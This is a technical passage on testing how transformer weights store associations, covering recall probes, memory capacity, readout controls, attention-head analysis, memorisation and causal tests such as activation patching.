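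A nearly full matrix can therefore have perfect recall with very small margins. Suppose a matrix stores 1,160 pairs, the rivals' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and every correct score is 4, just above its strongest rival. If further training lowers all the correct scores by 10% and leaves the rivals' scores unchanged, recall falls to about 86%. If it lowers them by 20%, recall falls to about 47%, even though each correct partner still scores 3.2 standard deviations above the average rival. With 65 pairs in the same number of dimensions, the strongest rival usually reaches only a third of the correct score, so lowering the correct scores by 20% would hardly affect recall.

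### What recall misses in an overfull matrix

Beyond capacity, many correct partners lose first place but still rank well. For a plain sum, Barnfield and colleagues estimate that a correct partner outranks a fraction

$$\Phi\!\left(Z + \frac{d}{\sqrt{p}}\right)$$

of its rivals, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $Z$ is a standard normal variable that differs from pair to pair. With $d = 128$ and $p = d^2 = 16{,}384$ pairs, the median partner outranks 84% of its rivals. Yet only about 0.2% of partners come first, so a tester who looked only at recall would probably conclude that the matrix had stored almost nothing.

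Such a partial memory can still be useful if later layers narrow down the choice. Barnfield and colleagues therefore propose a weaker test, the tail-average margin, which compares the correct score with the average of the $k$ strongest rivals. If the correct score is higher, the partner must be among the top $k$ candidates. When $k$ is a tenth of the candidates, their formula predicts that nearly all pairs can pass this test up to a capacity of about $0.25\,d^2$, or roughly 4,000 pairs for $d = 128$. That is more than three times the limit for perfect recall. For a large matrix with a low score, reporting the median rank of the correct partners as well would take little extra work.

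### Room without a clear signal

A matrix with ample capacity can also score badly because training has not yet distinguished the correct pairs from chance pairings. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* analyses this for a one-layer transformer with random embeddings and a finite number of training sequences. Each sequence has $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$. A trigger vector marks one token, and the label is that token's partner under a fixed one-to-one rule. The model has to find the marked token with attention and recall its partner with the value matrix.

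Training takes three gradient steps, first on the value matrix, then on the key-query matrix, then on the value matrix again. During the first step attention is uniform, so the value matrix learns from an average over the whole sequence. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, each sequence is 10,000 tokens long, and each label has about nine training sequences. Across those nine sequences, the marked token appears about 18 times, nine times in the marked position and about nine times elsewhere by chance. Any other token appears about nine times on average, but among 10,000 tokens, a few will appear 22 times or more by chance and outscore the marked token. A probe after this first step would therefore often record a failure, even though the marked token appears about twice as often as an average one.

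If the second step teaches attention to pick out the marked token, almost all of these chance occurrences disappear, and the third step on the value matrix becomes easy. The paper accordingly finds that the model reaches near-perfect accuracy if and only if attention can distinguish the marked token. Leaving out logarithmic factors, an attention-only model trained on $N$ sequences needs

$$d^2 \gtrsim \max\left\{V,\; \frac{V^{2/3} L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}}\right\}$$

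The first term is the room needed for $V$ pairs, and the second is the extra dimension needed to keep chance associations from misleading attention. The table gives rough values for a vocabulary of 10,000, again without logarithmic factors:

| Sequence length | Training sequences | Dimension needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 460 |

In the second row, a matrix with 1,000 dimensions would have more than enough room for the pairs but still fail to learn them in three steps. More data can make up for a smaller dimension. In experiments with sequences about as long as the vocabulary, the required number of matrix entries grew as $V^{2.02}$ when $N$ grew as $V \log V$, and as $V^{1.42}$ when $N$ grew as $V^{1.5}$. The theory predicts exponents of 2 and 1.32. The paper also proves a lower bound showing that part of the trade-off affects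 any method that relies on noisy versions of the untrained attention layer's averages.

The failure need not last, since the same kind of model improved to nearly the best possible capacity when it was trained for 16 passes through the data with Adam, a common optimiser. A low score early in training may therefore reflect too little data or training for that sequence length. The problem may be in attention even if the tester probes the value matrix. Bietti and colleagues largely avoided this problem in the freezing experiment, where $W_O^2$ learned well under uniform attention. They used only 65 characters and generated 512 new sequences for every iteration.

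### A memory that fitted readouts missed

*Constant-Memory Recall* contains a clear case in which a readout failed on a memory that the model was using. The model with almost perfect recall of 32 pairings is not a transformer. It has two blocks, and each keeps a $64 \times 64$ matrix that changes as the model reads. The pairings are new in every sequence, so the model writes them into this state while it runs, and training only determines how it writes and reads. With $k_t$ for the key, $v_t$ for the value and $\beta_t$ for the strength of the update, the state changes by

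$$S_t - S_{t-1} = \beta_t\,\big(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t\big)\, k_t^\top$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for this key. The model adds the outer product of this difference and the key, so it replaces some or all of what the same key returned earlier. If the key has length one and $\beta_t = 1$, then $S_t k_t = v_t$.

To find out which state the model needs, the experimenter let it read the pairings, set one of the two matrices to zero, and then asked for a partner. The model answered from the saved matrices and the new query alone, so everything it knew about the pairings had to come from those matrices. The accuracies for the three training runs were:

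| State set to zero | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.0339 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 |
| Second block | 0.9995 | 0.9949 | 0.9990 |

The first block's state is therefore necessary for recall, and the other block's state hardly matters. In the second and third runs, accuracy fell far below the chance level of 0.031, so the damaged model was not guessing at random among the 32 candidates. For example, it would score zero if it repeated the item named in the query, because no item is its own partner.

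The experimenter then tried to read the values directly. They used ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients, to predict the vector of the correct value. They fitted it on 24,576 examples and tested it on 4,096 queries. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the predicted and correct vectors point in the same direction.

| Input to the readout | Mean cosine similarity | Shuffled control |
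|---|---|---|
| First block's state, applied to the query | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Second block's state, applied to the query | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| Hidden vector just before the output layer | 0.894 | 0.094 |

The readout of the first block's state was almost no better than the control, although the model cannot recall the pairings without that state. At the end of the model, a linear readout could recover most of the information, presumably because the later layers had converted it into a more accessible form.

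The paper calls these readout results descriptive. They come from a separate calibration model, not from the three runs in the ablation test, and the experimenter chose the penalty strength using the same queries that tested the readouts. That choice would tend to make the readouts look better, so it can't explain why they failed. The paper also notes that other linear readouts might have succeeded, and that the failure does not show that the storage is nonlinear.

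Reconstructing a vector is also harder than the model's task, which was only to score the right value above 31 others. A poor reconstruction can still be closer to the right value than to any other candidate. A recall probe tests this easier task. For this state, a tester could record the keys and values that the model writes, feed each key to the final matrix, and check whether the value paired with it scores highest. Success would show that the first block stores the pairs as the update formula suggests and that the ridge readouts used the wrong query or target. If this probe also failed, the ablation would still be good evidence that the state contained the pairings in some form.

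The same paper reports another low score: with 48 pairings instead of 32, the model's accuracy was 0.0189, about the chance level of 0.0208. That model had trained for only 5,000 steps instead of 20,000, so the score could reflect too little training rather than a full memory. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about capacity.

### Checking that the probe could have succeeded

Because of failures like this, research on trained classifiers distinguishes information that is present from information that a particular readout can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests only whether the information is linearly decodable. In one line of work it covers, a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes did. More flexible readouts miss less information,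 but they are also more likely to learn the task themselves.

A low score is more informative if the tester has first run a positive control, which means trying the probe on data that certainly contain the signal. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) used one in testing whether Cloe, a language model converted to weights with only three possible values, had lost its specialist knowledge or merely failed to express it. The linear classifier scored 100% on artificial data that contained the answer in linear form and about chance when the signal was absent. On 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, where guessing would give 25%, it then scored 43.76% with the original model's internal vectors and 26.19% with Cloe's.

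The paper concludes that the information is largely absent from Cloe's final layer. The control makes this more convincing, since the same method succeeded on artificial data and, to a lesser degree, on the original model. But the artificial signal was also linear, so the control does not rule out that the conversion left the information in a nonlinear form.

For a recall probe, an equivalent control would add pairs of known strength to the matrix and check whether the probe recovers them. Suppose a 128-dimensional matrix consists only of its random starting values, with entries of variance $1/d$. These alone give every candidate a random score of typical size 0.09, and the largest of 64 wrong scores is usually about 0.2. If the tester adds 65 pairs of equal strength, a rough calculation gives the following recall:

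| Strength of the added pairs | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | About 5% |
| 0.2 | About 40% |
| 0.4 | Over 90% |

At a strength of 0.05, all 65 pairs are in the matrix, but the probe can barely detect them because of background noise from the starting matrix. If the experimenter saved the starting matrix, subtracting it from the trained one would remove this noise and raise recall for the same 65 pairs to almost 100%.

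## Do the probes carry over to larger and pre-trained models

The simplified model has frozen embeddings and one head per layer, so its target memories are known in advance. Bietti and colleagues also trained more realistic models on their synthetic data.

In one experiment, they trained all the parameters, including the embeddings, replaced the linear $W_F$ with a two-layer network with a ReLU, and added layer normalisation. The curves for loss, accuracy and recall looked much like those of the simplified model. With these changes, training could have distributed the computation differently across the weights, but the same target memories still fitted the trained model.

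Another experiment used four attention heads in each layer. One first-layer head did most of the attending to the previous token, but several second-layer heads shared the induction task. The target memory for any single second-layer matrix is therefore unknown, because each head might store only some of the pairs or store all of them weakly.

A tester can partly get around this. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so if several heads attend to the same token, their joint effect is that of the matrix

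$$W_{\text{joint}} = \sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}$$

A recall probe of this sum would find a pair even if no single head ranked it first. Key-query matrices can't be summed this way, because each head applies its own softmax before the layer adds the heads' outputs. Bietti and colleagues also point out that a mechanism may appear in different heads in different training runs, so a tester has to find the relevant heads again for each model.

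### Adapting the target memory

The associative-memory account applies fairly well to models with moving embeddings, low-rank matrices and normalisation. It is harder to apply to non-linear layers and summed inputs, because the tester has to know which combinations of vectors the model uses.

If the embeddings change during training, the list of pairs can stay the same, and the tester recalculates the vectors at every checkpoint. But a rising score may come from a change in the matrix or in the embeddings. Testing the new matrix with the old embeddings would help separate the two effects. Trained embeddings may also be far from orthogonal, since words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors, and this adds interference between pairs.

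Low rank arises because a head usually works in fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Its key-query matrix is a product of two thin matrices, and so is its value-output matrix. Suppose the target memory is $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, the head has $d'$ dimensions, and training starts from two random matrices, $U_0$ and $V_0$. Bietti and colleagues showed that the product $\frac{d}{2d'}\,UV$ stores the same pairs if

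$$U = U_0 + \sum_i y_i\,(V_0 x_i)^\top, \qquad V = V_0 + \sum_i (U_0^\top y_i)\, x_i^\top$$

The matrix $V_0$ turns each input into a random code of $d'$ numbers, and $U$ has learned to turn this code into the right output. $V$ has also learned to produce the code that $U_0$ turns into the right output. Each of these two routes contributes half of the final score. The tester should therefore probe the product of $U$ and $V$, because neither matrix alone maps inputs to outputs.

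The short codes overlap more than the full vectors do. With four heads of 32 dimensions each, a typical overlap is 0.18, compared with 0.09 in 128 dimensions. This makes recall noisier, although a matrix with a quarter of full rank can still store several hundred pairs.

The simplest form of normalisation divides a vector by its length. This doesn't change which candidate scores highest for a given input, so it doesn't affect recall. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the mean and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. These steps can change the ranking, so a careful test would include them.

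Normalisation also changes what training stores. If the model normalises the output $Wx$, the update for token $k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lVert Wx \rVert}\left(I - \frac{(Wx)(Wx)^\top}{\lVert Wx \rVert^2}\right) w_U(k)\, x^\top$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of $w_U(k)$ that points in the direction of $Wx$. Once $W$ returns the right output for an input, further examples hardly strengthen that input-output pair. Bietti and colleagues expect this to even out the strengths of frequent and rare pairs.

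A linear memory cannot store a separate output for a combination of vectors, but many facts need one. "France" together with "capital" should give "Paris", while "France" together with "language" should give "French". A non-linear feed-forward layer can store such combinations:

$$F(x) = \sum_m v_m\, \sigma(u_m^\top x - b), \qquad u_m = \frac{u_i + u_k}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a ReLU and $b$ is a threshold. If all the embeddings are orthogonal, an input of "France" plus "capital" has an overlap of 1 with its own stored combination and 0.5 with "France" plus "language". With $b = 0.75$, only the correct entry gives a nonzero output.

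However, the embedding of "France" alone has an overlap of only 0.71 with either combination, so the layer returns nothing. A recall probe that used single embeddings would miss both facts. Bietti and colleagues showed that such a layer could exist, but not how training might produce one.

### Reading pre-trained heads through the vocabulary

In a pre-trained model, the probe can still use the model's own vocabulary as inputs and candidates. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, combined each head's value and output matrices into one matrix $W_{VO}$ and calculated $e_i^\top W_{VO}\, e_j$ for every pair of token embeddings. This is an associative memory lookup in row-vector form, with $e_i$ as the input and $e_j$ as the output. They inspected the 50 highest-scoring pairs for selected heads from the 384 in GPT-2 medium. Some heads favoured pairs related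 to geography or gender, and others completed parts of words.

An exact translation into vocabulary terms would require an inverse of the embedding matrix, but the top few entries of that translation represented the vectors poorly. Plain dot products worked better, but they are a practical choice for making short lists readable, so a pair's absence from a list is weak evidence that the head doesn't store it. Dar and colleagues also had no list of right answers for these heads.

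Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, added one. Their method, MAPS, starts with a list $D_R$ of token pairs that express a relation, such as countries and their capitals. It then scores each head by the fraction of pairs for which the target $t$ is among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens for the source $s$:

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big\{t \in \mathrm{top}_k\big(e_s^\top W_{VO}\, U\big)\big\}$$

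where the columns of $U$ are the output embeddings. With $k = 1$, this is the recall score for a target memory containing the pairs in $D_R$. One of the 20 relations is copying, which pairs each token with itself, just like the target memory of $W_O^2$.

For most relations, Elhelo and Geva used $k = 10$ with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and $k = 25$ with the 130,000 tokens of Llama-3.1. They counted a head as implementing a relation if its score was at least 15%. The chance score is about 0.02% in both cases, so 15% is clear evidence of an association, but a head with that score may leave most of the pairs unexplained. Many heads implemented several relations, and a single relation was usually spread over many heads to different degrees.

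They then ran the models to check these scores. In Llama-3.1 8B, a head's score correlated strongly with its actual outputs for most relations, for example 0.85 for capitals. For the last letter of a word, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could also attend to the rest of the prompt. In Pythia 12B, they removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and measured accuracy:

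| Relation | Full model | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

The result for capitals is strong evidence that the model needs these heads for that relation in particular. For comparatives, removing the heads also did considerable damage to other tasks. Copying still worked in about two thirds of cases, so other heads or layers can probably do some of the copying.

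MAPS does not test key-query matrices, so it can't show whether a head finds the right token to copy. It also misses relations that single-token pairs cannot express, and it finds few relations in early layers, where vectors may not yet resemble output tokens.

No published work appears to have applied the original probes, with their separate target memories for key-query and output matrices, to a frontier-scale model. The most similar method is MAPS, which Elhelo and Geva tested on models as large as Llama-3.1 70B.

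### Bigram subnetworks

Ordinary token transitions raise a different problem, because a model may compute them across several layers. Chang and Bergen's subnetworks can capture such a computation, since their trained mask selects weights from the whole model. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters, about 10 million non-embedding weights were enough to closely imitate bigram predictions, regardless of model size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, too many for these weights to store separately, so they have to share structure between transitions and use information in the embeddings.

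The subnetworks remained after the full models had begun to make better predictions. For Pythia 1B, the best subnetwork's per-token loss had a correlation of 0.987 with a bigram model's, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The subnetworks became most accurate around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model had most resembled a bigram model. Testing only the full model's predictions would therefore have missed the continued learning of bigrams.

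Chang and Bergen also found that much of the change from representing the current token to predicting the next one happens in the first layer. They fitted linear maps between each layer's vectors and the model's input and output vectors, and measured how much these maps rotate the vectors. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the median rotation needed to reach the output vectors from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. A probe that applies a later matrix to plain input embeddings might therefore test vectors that the matrix rarely receives.

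For a specific transition, such as "Barack" to "Obama", a tester could run the subnetwork and read the probability, but this would not show which matrix stores the pair. Training the mask can also create part of the result, as happened in models with random weights, particularly when Chang and Bergen gave them trained embeddings. In trained models, however, removing the subnetwork made them repeat one frequent token, while removing a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect. MAPS, by contrast, scores a chosen pair in a particular head without any training, but the score leaves out the feed-forward layers and may differ greatly from the model's final prediction.

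### Memorised passages are not chains of pairs

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested how the passages a model reproduces word for word depend on the prompt. They continued training two copies of a Pythia checkpoint on almost identical data, but added new passages, repeated at fixed intervals, to only one copy's data. The other copy served as a control.

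Huang and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a vector inside a running model with the vector from the same place in another run. If the prediction changes, it depended on the original vector. They replaced vectors at the prompt's tokens with vectors from random text, and some memorised tokens didn't change. These often depended on nearby grammar instead, as when a closing bracket followed an opening one. Most of the tokens that did depend on the prompt relied on vectors from the middle layers, which represent more than the identity of a single token.

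Huang and colleagues also inserted vectors from the model that had memorised the passages into the control. With vectors from the last layer, the control produced the next memorised token in 85% of cases, but no intervention could make it produce four in a row more than very rarely. To find out how much of the work the control's own weights could do, they compared three interventions on each feed-forward layer:

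$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Each $p$ is the share of cases in which the control produced the memorised token. For $p_{\text{none}}$, they inserted only the vectors around the feed-forward layer. For $p_{\text{in}}$, they also inserted the layer's input, and for $p_{\text{out}}$, its output. If $p_{\text{none}}$ were 10%, $p_{\text{in}}$ 40% and $p_{\text{out}}$ 60%, the control's weights would reproduce 60% of the layer's effect. They tested attention layers the same way.

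$R$ was above 50% for most layers, even though the control had never seen the passages. $R$ was around 30% in a few early layers, which probably hold more of the passage-specific information. The control also predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly without any intervention. Recalling memorised text therefore relies heavily on general language skills, and a list of the text's token pairs would be a poor target memory for any one matrix.

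*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) also suggests that memorisation is spread out. The researchers learned which attention heads they could remove from a model without worsening its predictions on a benchmark text. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL reduced the number of passages it reproduced from 5,540 to 473, with 32-token prompts and continuations. Its perplexity on the benchmark improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of random heads reduced the number of passages to 330 but raised perplexity to 146.82. A different benchmark selected a different set of heads, and removing those also suppressed memorisation.

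These numbers don't show that the removed heads stored the passages. A passage counts as reproduced only if all 32 tokens of its continuation are right. If errors were independent, a model that got 93% of the tokens right would reproduce only about 10% of the passages. The drop may reflect many slightly weaker predictions rather than lost memories. The gap between the top two scores on memorised text fell from 7.68 to 3.86, which is consistent with this explanation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe their evidence about the mechanism as correlational.

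Eichin and colleagues saw a similar gap between predicting tokens and reproducing whole passages during the training of Pythia 1B. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was right for over 80% of the tokens in passages that it later memorised, but it could not yet reproduce many of those passages in full. They also found that passages repeated more than five times in the training data were more likely to be overwritten by updates from other text, which may be why the model needed the repetition. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, concludes that there are still very basic gaps in our understanding of how memorisation develops.

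### Factual recall in different model families

Where a model recalls a fact also seems to vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject, restored the original output of one component in one layer, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early feed-forward layers had the largest effect at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, early attention layers also had a large effect.

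A second test gave a different picture. Choe and colleagues restored the whole vector at one layer but kept the noisy output of one component in the layer where its effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovery this removed:

| Model | Noisy attention output | Noisy feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
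| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this measure, feed-forward layers were much more important in all four models. Choe and colleagues suspected that information could bypass a single blocked attention layer, so they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related to the subject. Blocking early attention this way substantially reduced that count in most Qwen models.

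They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. The evidence fits that conclusion, but attention also has to combine the tokens of a longer name. Without attention, the vector at "Tower" might contain nothing about "Eiffel", and the model would fail to identify the subject even if the facts were in a feed-forward layer. The last test also blocked more layers and measured a different outcome, so it does not directly overturn the result in the table.

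The relevant component can also differ within a model family. Blocking early attention caused the clearest drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The DeepSeek models in the comparison were Qwen or LLaMA models trained further to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They mostly kept the pattern of their base model, so the results show little about DeepSeek's own architecture. Anyone probing for facts would first have to locate the relevant component in each model.

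### What causal tests have to add

A head in a pre-trained model can have a high recall score for countries and capitals without affecting the model's answers. The head may never attend to the country, or a later layer may cancel its output. Activation patching can test whether the model uses the stored pairs. The experimenter saves the head's output on "The capital of Italy is" and inserts it while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the model uses the pairs, the score of "Rome" should rise and that of "Paris" should fall. This test is more specific than an ablation because it also predicts the rise for "Rome", whereas a fall for "Paris" alone could come from general damage to the model.

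A key-query matrix needs a different test. An experimenter could use a prompt with two possible source tokens and swap the vectors the head uses to compute their keys, leaving the values unchanged. If the matrix matches the query to one of these vectors, attention should move to that vector's new position.

Patching shows that a prediction depends on a vector, but not which weights produced that vector. To test a single stored pair, the experimenter could remove it from the matrix. For vectors of length one, the edit is

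$$W' = W - (v_j^\top W u_i)\, v_j u_i^\top$$

The lookup for this pair then returns zero, while pairs with nearly orthogonal vectors barely change. If the model stops answering "Paris" for France but still gets the other capitals right, it probably relied on that entry. Trained embeddings of similar words overlap, so the capitals of neighbouring countries would be useful controls. If several heads store the pair, editing one may have no effect, so the experimenter would have to edit them together.
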